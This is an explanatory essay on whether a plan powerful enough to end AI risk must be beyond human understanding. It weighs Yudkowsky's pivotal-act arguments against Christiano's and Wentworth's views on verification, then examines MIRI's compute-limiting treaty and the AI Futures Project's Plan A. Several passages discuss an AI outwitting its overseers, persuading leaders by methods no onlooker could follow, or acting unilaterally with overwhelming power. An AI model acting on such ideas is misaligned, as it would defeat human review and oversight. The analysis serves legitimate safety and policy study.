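# Whether a plan powerful enough to end AI risk must be too complex for people to understand

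## What it means for a plan to be powerful, and for people to understand it

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers expect that a developer will one day be able to build a system that could kill humanity or permanently strip it of power. Some of them also think that only a very powerful plan could prevent this everywhere, and that such a plan would have to use knowledge people lack. If they are right, nobody could check the plan before someone carried it out. Yet governments have changed the behaviour of whole states with treaties, blockades and threats that take only a few sentences to describe. Whether a powerful plan must be hard to understand depends on what "powerful" and "understand" mean, and writers on the subject often use both words loosely.

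### The acute risk period

The *acute risk period* is the time during which some developer could build an AI that destroys or disempowers humanity, and nothing reliably prevents it. The idea was central to the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit. MIRI (2017) argued that to choose a good long-run future well, people need a stable period to learn and deliberate without hurry. In its view, they cannot have one while an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with human or greater ability across most intellectual tasks, might cause a catastrophe within a few decades, so somebody must first end the acute risk period. MIRI expected this to take a new "risk-mitigating technology". It thought the most likely way to get one in time was an early AGI with deliberately limited abilities, which would carry out a small set of science and engineering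 tasks. It called this its mainline scenario and acknowledged that less likely routes existed.

The case for one large action rests on a time limit that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, described in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. The chips that run AI are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build a dangerous system. He wrote that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do it too. He shows no calculation behind those figures, but his argument requires only that others catch up soon. If they do, a careful leader gains little by building a weak, harmless system, because the next developer can still build a strong one. If all the big developers held back together, they would only delay the deadline, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped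 worldwide. On this view, the leaders must use their head start to change everyone else's situation.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky calls such a step a *pivotal act*, meaning an action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, usually by preventing anyone from building a catastrophic AI. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), reserves the term for actions that make a large positive difference "a billion years later". The entry illustrates this with a card game in which a dealer turns over cards until an ace appears. Aces represent superintelligences, and red ones are good while black ones are fatal. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10 per cent red to 90 per cent red would be pivotal, but one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would not be,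 though it would be very welcome.

Until November 2021, Arbital also used "pivotal" for disasters, such as an AI taking over the universe. An editor then limited the word to good outcomes, with Yudkowsky's agreement, and moved the disasters under "existential catastrophe". Older texts may therefore use the broader meaning, which affects any claim about how hard pivotal acts are, because wrecking the world may be far easier than saving it.

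Yudkowsky's stock illustration is "burn all GPUs". GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips used to train most large AI models, and in his example an AGI would build microscopic machines to find and destroy them worldwide. He says he does not advocate this. The machines would have to work in an immensely complicated open environment, which would make the AI controlling them needlessly hard to align. He offers the example as a "mild overestimate" of the power a real pivotal act would take, and uses it to test safety techniques. If a technique could not align a system able to shut down every GPU in the world, he thinks it fails to address the real problem.

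A *pivotal weak act* would be a pivotal act that an AI could perform while being too weak to be dangerous, and that people could not already perform without it. Yudkowsky asserts that there are none. The term excludes anything governments could do today, so his denial does not settle whether people could end the danger by means they already have. He thinks they cannot, for separate reasons. Arbital's entry is not categorical on this point, since it lists a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

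A critic in *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that the concept of a pivotal act replaces a messy problem with a tidy but harder one, and challenged readers to name any pivotal act from the last three billion years.

### Power, length, novelty and opacity

People arguing about plans to end AI risk tend to conflate four properties: how large a plan's effect is, how long its description is, how new the knowledge it uses is, and how hard it is to understand. A plan can rate high on any one of these without rating high on the others.

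People usually use "power" to mean the size of an effect. *Leverage* is the size of the effect compared with the effort and resources that go into it. A country that turns its whole economy over to war production achieves a great deal but uses enormous effort and resources, so its leverage is modest despite its high power. In *Leverage Points*, the systems analyst Donella Meadows wrote that a company, a city or an ecosystem has places where a small shift in one thing produces big changes in everything. In an earlier essay, which *Nonprofit Quarterly* reprinted as *Places to Intervene in a System* (1997), she passed on a warning from her teacher Jay Forrester that people often know by intuition where a leverage point is, but then push it in the wrong direction.

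A plan's length is hard to measure. "Burn all GPUs" is three words long, but it describes only the result, not the steps towards it. A fair count would include everything a competent reader needs to see why the plan would work, which in this case includes a great deal of engineering that nobody has done.

Valuable new knowledge can be short and easy to understand, as an example from Yudkowsky shows. Artificial neural networks pass their signals through simple mathematical functions. For decades most designers used an S-shaped curve, the sigmoid, which carried training signals badly through networks of many layers. The function that later replaced it, max(x, 0), turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A student can follow it in minutes, though researchers took decades to discover, test and adopt it. Yudkowsky uses the example to show how valuable a textbook from the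 future would be.

A plan's *mechanism* is the chain of causes by which it is meant to produce its main effect. A plan is *legible* if a competent person can follow its mechanism and test it against what is already known, and *opaque* if competent people cannot follow the mechanism even when someone shows it to them. Philosophers of science have a related notion, which Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, describes as an inability to survey the steps from a known input to a desirable output in time to be of use to the person responsible. The time condition matters in practice because a minister who must decide within days cannot use a proof that takes ten years to check.

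Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, notes that the usual accounts attribute people's failure to understand a process to a lack of technical skill, a failure to meet standards of good practice, or the nature of the person or other agent trying to understand it. Training can fix the lack of skill, and better documentation can often fix the bad practice. Only the third cause, the limits of the agent, would keep a plan opaque to competent reviewers with full documentation. An opaque process also need not be powerful. For example, people may be unable to trace the workings of a neural network that does nothing but sort holiday photographs.

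### Four things a reviewer may or may not understand

Even a plan people can understand may surprise those who approve it, because they can know how a measure works without knowing how to carry it out, what else it will cause, or how long it will last. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 shows how much better people can understand some of these things than others.

The Strait of Hormuz is the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf and a standard example of a *chokepoint*, a route, supplier or network node that many actors depend on and cannot quickly replace. Commercial traffic through it collapsed after war between Iran and the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. The mechanism can be explained in one sentence: most of the Gulf's oil leaves by a single narrow channel, so if ships dare not use it, most of the oil does not arrive. According to the US Energy Information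 Administration (EIA, 2026), the oil passing through the strait fell from 21.6 million barrels a day in the last quarter of 2025 to 4.9 million in the second quarter of 2026.

An admiral could not learn how to close a strait from that sentence. Nobody built a barrier across the Strait of Hormuz, and some ships kept crossing. According to Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026), a maritime security centre counted 17 tankers struck between 1 and 26 November, and said that attacks, surveillance and radio calls involving Iran's Revolutionary Guard kept up the pressure on merchant shipping. US naval data showed about 32 US-assisted crossings a day in late November, against an average of 138 vessels a day in 2025, though the two figures count different categories of traffic. Iran claimed that some tankers had hit mines, but no official authority had confirmed it. Nine months into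 the crisis, an outsider could explain why the closure hurt and still be unsure how it was enforced.

The side effects of the Strait of Hormuz closure spread well beyond oil. UN News' *Strait of Hormuz disruption hits energy, fertilizer and industrial trade* (2026) reported an International Trade Centre analysis of 12 products that the Gulf economies export. Between April 2025 and April 2026, their exports of liquefied natural gas fell by 95 per cent, urea (a fertiliser) by 83 per cent, methanol by 80 per cent and polypropylene, a plastic used in packaging, by only 24 per cent. Japan had bought 91 per cent of its crude from economies that depend on the strait, and its total crude imports fell by 64 per cent in April, while Thailand's rose because its refiners had moved early to secure cargoes elsewhere. Months after the closure began, the UN's trade and development body still did not expect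 a full picture until the second half of the year, according to Global Issues' *Full Effects of Strait of Hormuz Disruption* (2026).

A more diligent reviewer could have put fertiliser and packaging on the list in February, but no reviewer could have completed it, because many of its entries are other people's responses to the closure. Even someone who fully understood the closure on its first day would have had to guess at decisions nobody had yet made. For example, Saudi Arabia sent oil to the Red Sea port of Yanbu to avoid the strait. Attacks on shipping in the Bab el-Mandeb, at the southern end of that sea, then helped cut Yanbu's exports by about half in August, according to the EIA.

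The specialists also misjudged how long the closure would last. The agency could not run its forecasting model without assuming a reopening date, and its administrator, Tristan Abbey, said in EIA's *Hormuz closure and related production outages are key drivers* (2026) that "we've never seen it reopen". That April forecast assumed that the conflict would end by the end of the month. In May EIA moved the end of the closure to late May, and in June the *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) moved the return of oil shipments to the third quarter. After the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 18 June, EIA treated the strait as open and forecast that Brent crude, the global benchmark, would average $74 a barrel in the third quarter. Brent averaged $91 in August. In October it averaged $124, $10 more than in September, according to PortNews' *US energy agency sees Brent at $77 by late 2027*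 (2026), and by November the agency assumed that most production outside Iran would recover by the middle of 2027.

A measure can also lose much of its effect while it is still in force. The strait remained dangerous through September, but exporters had learned to use pipelines, switch off their tankers' tracking systems and transfer cargoes at sea. MarineLink's *As Global Stockpiles Dry Up, US EIA Rises Oil Price Forecast* (2026) reported that these workarounds had helped bring Gulf oil flows, excluding Iran's, back above 81 per cent of their pre-war level.

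The closure was legible throughout by the definition above, because legibility depends only on the mechanism. Being legible did not enable anyone to forecast the price of diesel, and a reviewer who mistook legibility for predictability would have approved far more than he understood.

### The question

The question is whether any plan strong enough to end the acute risk period must have a mechanism that competent people cannot follow, even when someone shows it to them. If so, people would have to trust whoever, or whatever, devised the plan. Otherwise they could judge whether it could work, though they would still have to find out how to carry it out, what else it would cause and how long it would last.

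Yudkowsky answers that people could not understand the plan, because a pivotal act beyond their present abilities would depend on facts about the world that only an AI had worked out. Another answer is that people can understand the plan, because the task requires an agreement among governments, such as the international halt to progress toward smarter-than-human AI that MIRI (2024) has itself sought since 2023. A third answer is that no single plan is needed. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts that humanity should make a large change of course, but objects to relying on one act by one person, institution or AI system to achieve all of it.

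## The argument that a world-saving plan must exceed human understanding

Yudkowsky makes his case that people could not understand such a plan in six of the numbered points of *AGI Ruin*, which MIRI published in June 2022. He called the essay a poorly organised list of "individual rants", and readers have to assemble this argument for themselves. In its strongest form it has five steps:

1. A plan that ends the acute risk period must stop every other developer from building a catastrophic AI, and must do so soon after the first developer becomes able to build one (point 6).
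2. People cannot carry out any such plan today, so they would have to get one from an AI (point 7).
3. An AI that produces a plan people could not produce must have worked out facts about the world that they do not know (point 30).
4. People who do not know those facts cannot work out what the plan would do (points 28, 29 and 30).
5. Therefore no output of an AI is both checkable by people and sufficient to save the world (point 30).

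Yudkowsky argues in point 28 that a powerful AI searches among options people never consider, so they cannot list in advance what it might propose. In point 29 he adds that its proposals take effect in the real world, which people know only in part, so nobody can tell from reading a plan whether its consequences will be good. Neither claim assumes a malicious AI. On this argument, people could not assess a plan even from an AI that sincerely wanted to help, and possible deception would add further problems.

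If the argument is sound, it rules out an attractive way of using a dangerous AI, which is to isolate the system, ask it for a written plan, study the plan, and act on it only if it is good. Yudkowsky regards a plan that people could check this way as another kind of pivotal weak act, and he denies that any such acts exist.

### Why people cannot carry out such a plan today

The demand that a plan stop every other developer specifies only what the plan must achieve, not how it would work. Yudkowsky says in different places that the next developer would destroy the world six months, one year, two years or three years later. A reviewer could learn far more in three years than in six months. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022) denies that any single act has to be decisive. But even if we accept the demand in full, the plans that meet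 it can differ in how easy they are to understand. A worldwide ban that every developer obeyed would meet it, and a child could understand the ban. A swarm of microscopic machines that destroyed every GPU would also meet it, but no engineer today could explain how the machines worked.

People may be unable to carry out a plan because they lack knowledge, lack labour or other means, or cannot agree to do it. The microscopic machines are an example of missing knowledge, since their design might depend on chemistry that no one has studied.

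A plan can also be limited by a shortage of labour. A customs service may know exactly how to inspect a shipping container but have only enough staff to open one in fifty. An AI that did the work of thousands of inspectors would make full inspection possible without adding any new ideas to the plan. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith recalls an earlier essay in which he urged people to try extremely hard to use AI labour to improve civilisation's ability to handle the alignment problem. Some of that labour might produce new science, but much of it could be familiar work done faster and in greater quantity.

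A plan can also fail because people don't reach an agreement, even when everyone involved understands it. Two neighbours who each pay for armed guards might both prefer to dismiss them, and a contract to do so could fit on one page. They keep the guards because neither trusts the other to comply.

Only a lack of knowledge can make a plan opaque, but a plan can also be out of reach because people lack other things, such as political agreement. Yudkowsky does not separate these cases when he derives opacity in point 30, which covers any pivotal act "that is not something we can go do right now". Suppose that every government able to host a large AI project agreed tomorrow to forbid such projects, roughly as MIRI now proposes, and had the means to enforce the ban. Point 30 would no longer apply to the ban, because people could now carry it out. But the ban's text, its power and people's understanding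 of it would not have changed, so its power cannot have been a reason to call it opaque.

Yudkowsky could also defend the link between power and opacity by arguing that somebody would probably have already carried out any plan that was powerful, understood and wanted. The powerful plans that remain should then mostly be ones nobody understands. This argument is good for plans that one person or company could carry out alone and profit from, but poor for plans that need many governments to act together, because those can go undone for decades even when everyone understands them.

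### From opposition to ignorance

In point 7, Yudkowsky writes that you cannot solve the problem of AI risk now "because you're opposed to other actors who don't want to be solved", and that those actors are on roughly your level. He concludes in the same sentence that you must be relying on a system able to do things "you could not figure out how to do yourself". His reason is that people are nowhere near being able to burn all GPUs.

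The sentence moves from people being unable to get their way to people being unable to work something out, which is a different problem. A general with a thousand soldiers may know exactly how he would take a fortress if he had fifty thousand. An adviser who found him the extra soldiers would not have to teach him anything about sieges. Yudkowsky also says, in point 6, that all known pivotal acts lie outside the Overton window, the range of policies that a society will seriously discuss, and he expects them to stay there. That claim is about what people will accept, and it would hold even if they understood every one of those acts.

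In a more careful version of the argument from opposition, opponents as clever as you will anticipate and block anything you can think of, so to win you need a move that neither of you could have thought of. This is nearly right for equal chess players, but a player who starts with an extra queen will usually beat an equally skilled opponent with moves that both of them see coming. A plan can likewise overcome equally clever opponents through greater resources or more allies, or end the contest by changing what they want. A surprising move can also be understandable, since an opponent who failed to foresee it can often understand it once it is made.

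Christiano wrote that in many of Yudkowsky's examples of pivotal acts, an AI company gains overwhelming hard power and uses it to enforce a fairly limited policy, such as restricting the availability of powerful computers. Anyone can understand that policy, but nobody can explain how the company would get the power. Christiano thought that preferring this route to ordinary policy influence required extreme confidence about the politics. He conceded that persuading governments to adopt such a policy would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gave it a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gave human survival by any route. In the same post, he acknowledged that coordination of this kind has often failed even when the stakes were clear.

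A political plan can still depend on knowledge people lack. Governments may refuse to sign an agreement because nobody can detect cheating, and an AI might invent a detector that relies on unfamiliar physics. Inspectors could test the detector on chips they had hidden themselves, even without understanding how it worked. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if the AI wins agreement by persuading leaders. He points out that people understand the human mind very poorly, as optical illusions and hypnosis suggest. An AI that exploited this ignorance might get every government to sign a one-page treaty that people could understand, using methods of persuasion that no onlooker could follow.

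### The air conditioner

Yudkowsky's best illustration of a plan that depends on knowledge its reader lacks is an air conditioner. In point 36 he imagines showing a correct design for one to somebody from the thirteenth century. In an ordinary air conditioner, a compressor squeezes a vapour, which heats it. The vapour releases heat outdoors and condenses into a liquid. The liquid then passes through a narrow valve into a low-pressure coil indoors, where it evaporates and absorbs heat from the room. To a medieval reader, the machine would be what Yudkowsky calls "magic". The reader could measure every pipe in the drawing and still have no reason to expect cold air, because the design relies on physical laws he has never heard of.

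*AGI Ruin* uses the air conditioner example to support a claim about an AI outwitting the people who guard it, but Yudkowsky had already applied the example to strategies in general in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). There he calls an agent "cognitively uncontainable" when people cannot hold all its possible strategies in their minds, as a novice cannot foresee everything a chess program might do. He reserves "strong" uncontainability for an agent that knows facts people lack and uses them in strategies they would not recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. His example here is an eleventh-century householder who could understand cooling a house with river water but would not see the point of a sketch of an air conditioner.

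The claim in point 28, that an AI searches options people cannot foresee, establishes only the ordinary kind of uncontainability. Yudkowsky needs the strong kind to show that people could not judge the plan, because people can sometimes check a solution they could not have found. For example, a chess novice who would never have found a three-move checkmate can confirm it in a few minutes once somebody plays it out.

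In point 30, Yudkowsky says that an AI with a pivotal plan knows, at the least, "that some action sequence results in the world we want". This does not show that people would be unable to judge the plan, because whoever first discovers any plan, including the person who finds the checkmate, knows that much before anyone else does. People would be unable to judge the AI's plan only if it also depended on facts that they needed and could not learn in time.

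Yudkowsky's eleventh-century example assumes that nobody runs the air conditioner for the householder or explains how it works. With an explanation, the householder would do much better. He has felt the wind cool his wet skin, so he already knows something about evaporation. He could also feel a cylinder grow warm as he forced air into it with a piston. He could test both ideas on a bench before anyone built the machine. A water wheel could drive the compressor, so he would not need the theory of electricity. He lacks training, which Alvarado's classification separates from the fixed limits of a person's mind.

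In a talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, the AI researcher John Schulman proposed making such teaching compulsory. Before taking any consequential action, an AI would need approval from a person who understood the reasons for the action and its benefits and drawbacks. The AI might first have to teach that person a lot of background and even give them a quiz. This could work well for a plan that used three new facts, but a plan that relied on a century of new science might take longer to teach than the deadline allowed.

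Yudkowsky himself seems to think that people could absorb a great deal of new knowledge quickly. He says that with a textbook from the future, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, which means they would have to understand enough of it to use it in that time. They would have a great advantage over the readers of an AI's plan, because nobody would have written the textbook to trick them.

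### Understanding all the effects

Yudkowsky also sets a very high standard for understanding in point 30. He writes that people could not figure out "all the results" of the AI's actions, and that an AI whose effects they could fully understand before it acted would be much weaker than humans in the field where it was acting.

People can understand a law without foreseeing all its effects. A government that cuts a speed limit from 60 to 50 kilometres an hour can explain why fewer people should die. The energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, so a car at the new limit carries about 31 per cent less energy than one at the old limit. The government cannot foresee every side effect, yet nobody calls the law incomprehensible for that reason. If a plan were beyond human understanding whenever people could not foresee all its effects, then almost everything governments do would be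 too, and the description would not distinguish an AI's plan from ordinary policy.

Yudkowsky asks for much less early in the essay, where he says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out a pivotal task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He wants good reason to believe the system will not kill everyone, and he says anyone who thinks he is asking for stricter alignment than this has misread him.

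A reviewer can also sensibly ask for good reason to believe that a plan will not end in catastrophe, which requires more than understanding how the plan works. Legislators can tolerate surprises from a speed limit because they can change it the next year, but a plan that changes the whole world may allow no second attempt. How hard it is to rule out disasters depends on what the plan uses. A plan that relies on inspectors counting chips could go badly wrong through corruption, evasion or war, but people have long experience of all three. If the plan uses machines that copy themselves, a reviewer who fully understood how they destroyed GPUs might still miss something else they would do. Yudkowsky's warning about outputs that pass through a poorly understood world is persuasive for the machines but much less so for the inspectors.

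### Christiano and Wentworth on checking

Christiano objected most directly to the idea that people cannot judge what they could not have produced. He thought Yudkowsky was probably wrong, and clearly overconfident, to claim that humans could not verify an AI's pivotal acts. The claim did not fit his experience of research and development, where he found checking "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain".

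When a reader asked for examples, he gave several. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Physicists can confirm that general relativity explains known phenomena far more easily than they could invent the theory, and can check what a Large Hadron Collider result shows more easily than they could build the collider. A buyer can judge a GPU or quantum computer by running experiments on it. A client can judge software by using it, asking its author for a clear explanation and having the author write good tests. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei makes a similar point with Sudoku puzzles, which are slow to solve but trivial to check, and with the code for a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to write although anyone can quickly see whether the site works.

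Most of these are finished products or theories for which the evidence is already available, while a plan to end the acute risk period is neither. "You don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs," Yudkowsky wrote, because people would notice. Christiano extended his claim to a chip's design and manufacturing process, which is closer to a plan, but said he had less first-hand experience of judging those. He also noted that a machine learning reviewer usually needs more than the paper, such as an independent replication or the code.

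In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth (2024) compared delegating alignment research to AI with buying household goods. If he picked something in his house at random, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, and researched it thoroughly, he expected to find that it was bad in ways he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to remove flaws that buyers do not see. He likewise expected alignment research delegated to AI to have flaws that people did not know to look for. He gave approximately zero probability to Christiano being right about this, although he still saw a significant chance that people could successfully hand most alignment work to AI.

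Other writers replied that a buyer can easily check the main thing about a chair, that one can sit on it. They also objected that Christiano had claimed only that checking is easier than producing, not that it is easy. Wentworth answered that people can seldom easily check all the properties that matter to them. A badly placed chair and screen may give their owner a sore neck hours later, and he may not connect the pain with the furniture.

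Christiano's comparison shows that people may still be able to judge a plan they could not have written, but not whether their judgement would be good enough to stake the world on. Wentworth's household evidence shows that buyers miss flaws, but mostly in secondary qualities, since the refrigerator he complains about presumably keeps his food cold. The corresponding danger is that reviewers correctly judge that a plan will stop other developers but overlook something else it will do.

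In the discussion under his post, Wentworth gave an example closer to a plan. A company with 100 workers makes an expensive product that it can launch only once, and the product fails if any worker makes a mistake. After it fails, the worker who built the backup yellow connector still cannot tell whether he was to blame. If each of 100 parts has a 99 per cent chance of working, and the parts fail independently, the whole product works only about 37 per cent of the time. With five parts, it works about 95 per cent of the time. So reviewers who are nearly certain of every step may still have good reason to doubt a plan with many steps.

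Experts can also miss a flaw when the whole argument is in front of them. Mathematicians generally accepted Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match, until one of them refuted it eleven years later. In a separate exchange about computer code, Christiano stressed that finding a security hole may be extremely hard, but confirming one that somebody else has found is usually quite easy. The people in charge of a plan could therefore give it to many hostile experts and reward each flaw they reported. If the experts reported none, that would be some evidence for the plan but not proof, since the error in Kempe's proof went undetected for eleven years.

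Wentworth suggested that if missing an error in a paper were punishable by death, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review one. Christiano replied that if making an error were punishable by death, nobody would be competent to write one either. By the same reasoning, people who refuse an AI's plan because they cannot be certain it is free of fatal errors should be at least as worried about their own plans.

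### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

Yudkowsky returned to the subject with Nate Soares, MIRI's president, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a response to the book, quotes their answer to the suggestion that an AI could solve the alignment problem for people. They say the AI required would be "too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". That is a reason not to run such an AI even if everything it wrote were clear.

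The book's companion website describes resistance as the main difficulty for governments that want to prevent the danger. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”* cautions officials against any plan that needs the consent of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and predicts that the heads of AI companies will "vociferously object to" the right plans. *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely* explains why Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a shutdown to a joint project. They want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually, but think people know so little about how to do it safely that it does not matter who is in charge. They also expect that if a joint project had failed a safety test three times, its leaders would go ahead at the fourth attempt to avoid the embarrassment of another delay. A government does not need to know how to build such AI safely in order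 to understand a proposal to stop building it.

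## The view that ending AI risk needs an agreement rather than an invention

Governments know how to ban an activity, look for people who continue it and punish them. On one view of AI risk, a plan to end the acute risk period requires little other knowledge, and governments need only decide to carry it out. Two groups have written long plans of this kind. Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about AI, has described a deal between the United States and China that would slow progress without stopping it. Both plans rely mainly on inspectors, business records and penalties, but a few parts call for techniques that nobody has fully developed.

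### The limit on training

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose limiting computing power. They would have preferred to limit what AI systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new system's abilities before training it. An inspector with the right records can count the calculations, which are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as a multiplication.

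The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to show its code and data to the treaty's technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Developers had already passed this ceiling when it was proposed. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Many of them are free to download, so no treaty could recall them. The draft would instead cap any further training of existing models at 10²³ FLOP.

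Counting operations requires no invention, but any limit on them is a guess because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues therefore propose a low ceiling that is easy to change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change it immediately for thirty days, after which the United States and China would have to agree to the change. People can understand why a ceiling would slow AI down even though they cannot prove that this particular ceiling is safe.

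### Finding the chips

Inspectors have to know where the chips are to enforce the ceiling. The treaty measures computing capacity in H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility, but could still own it and use it remotely. The table gives the authors' estimates of how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the two thresholds. It also shows how soon after the treaty took effect they hope authorities would have registered those clusters.

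| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The biggest data centres are easy to find because satellites can detect the buildings, the power lines and the waste heat. To find smaller ones, officials would check chip sellers' records, interview the technicians who install cooling systems, and run sting operations against smugglers. They might also visit every aluminium smelter, since a smelter uses about as much electricity as a large data centre and could hide one. Police and customs officers already do this kind of work.

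These are known methods, but nobody knows how completely they would work. Scher and colleagues think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be hard to find. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Their schedule is also inconsistent. The treaty text gives governments 120 days to locate every covered cluster and move it into a declared facility, while the appendix on finding chips allows two years for the smallest ones.

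New chips should be easier to track, because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. If inspectors could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop producing AI chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A declared data centre with 100,000 chips could exceed the training ceiling in under three hours, so inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing, especially whether they are training a new model or running an old one (*inference*). Some of the tools for this exist. Inspectors can watch through cameras, measure power use and repeat a sample of the declared work to check that the results match. They can also require slow cables between the chips, because training with 2025 methods moves far more data between chips than inference does.

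The most convenient tool would be a tamper-resistant control built into each chip, which would let inspectors monitor the chip remotely. Nobody has built one that would withstand a determined government. Scher and colleagues accept an outside estimate that an ideal version would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions might be ready within months.

The treaty has a fallback for this part, which seems to depend on an invention. If inspectors cannot establish what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. The halt could therefore begin without the missing technology, though how much useful AI people could keep during it would depend on that technology.

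The fallback would become harder to carry out as AI improved. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could advance the creation of superintelligence just by being run. If later models could do AI research themselves, inspectors would have to check what users were asking them to do, which the authors say might become impossible.

### The ban on research

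Limiting computing power would not be enough, because better algorithms reduce the amount needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. The treaty would therefore ban research into more capable general-purpose AI, into training methods that use much less computing power, and into ways of training outside monitored facilities. It would also ban work on more efficient AI chips. The bans would cover teaching or publishing the forbidden material, and paying someone abroad to work on it. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as diagnosing disease or driving cars.

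Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organisations that might cheat. Governments would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom a few hundred may be critical to the most advanced work. An intelligence agency could monitor that many people. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and any of them might have a good idea.

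All of this uses familiar methods, many of them borrowed from the control of nuclear secrets. The ban is easy to understand, but it may be the hardest part of the treaty to enforce. No instrument can detect an idea, and the paper concedes that a project might involve only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

### Enforcing the treaty

A government that suspected another of cheating could request an inspection, and the suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country could be inspected up to 20 times a year. But every inspection would need the unanimous approval of an executive council whose first two members would be the United States and China, so as drafted, either could veto an inspection on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its spies and satellites, which the treaty forbids anyone to obstruct.

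Punishments would begin with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, a member could sabotage a project, seize its chips or bomb its data centre, even in a country that had never signed. The attacker would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and other members would agree not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but only after surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters. None of this requires new technology, though it is uncertain whether one nuclear power would bomb another's data centre.

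Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would be "technically sufficient" to prevent superintelligence if governments implemented it today. They first wrote this in November 2025 and repeated it in a shorter version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), published in conference proceedings the following July. Both versions warn that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. A limit on new training also does not control what people can do with a finished model. By May 2026, the company Anthropic had withheld a model called Mythos from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported.

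The treaty has no end date and delays dangerous AI for as long as governments maintain it. Under the proposal, governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success lasting several years and there were strong controls on misuse. Humanity would still need to learn how to build superintelligence safely, but it could have decades to do so.

### The slower route in Plan A

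*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is written as a story. It presents its main course of action, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, describe a verified deal that bans runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. The two countries then spend a cautious decade working on alignment.

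According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China move their AI chips into audited data centres called "whitesites". Auditors check that monitoring technology is in place and that nobody has tampered with it, while others track new chips from the factory. The aim is for the United States to be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips are in whitesites, and for China to be similarly confident about American chips. The auditing is familiar work, but the monitoring technology still needs one to two years of development, according to an unsigned summary, *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026).

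If a country had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be 150,000, enough to exceed the MIRI treaty's training ceiling in under two hours. Scher and colleagues say the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not just their share of the total. A percentage makes more sense in Plan A because legal AI projects continue to grow, and a cheat with 1.5 per cent of a country's chips would have trouble keeping up.

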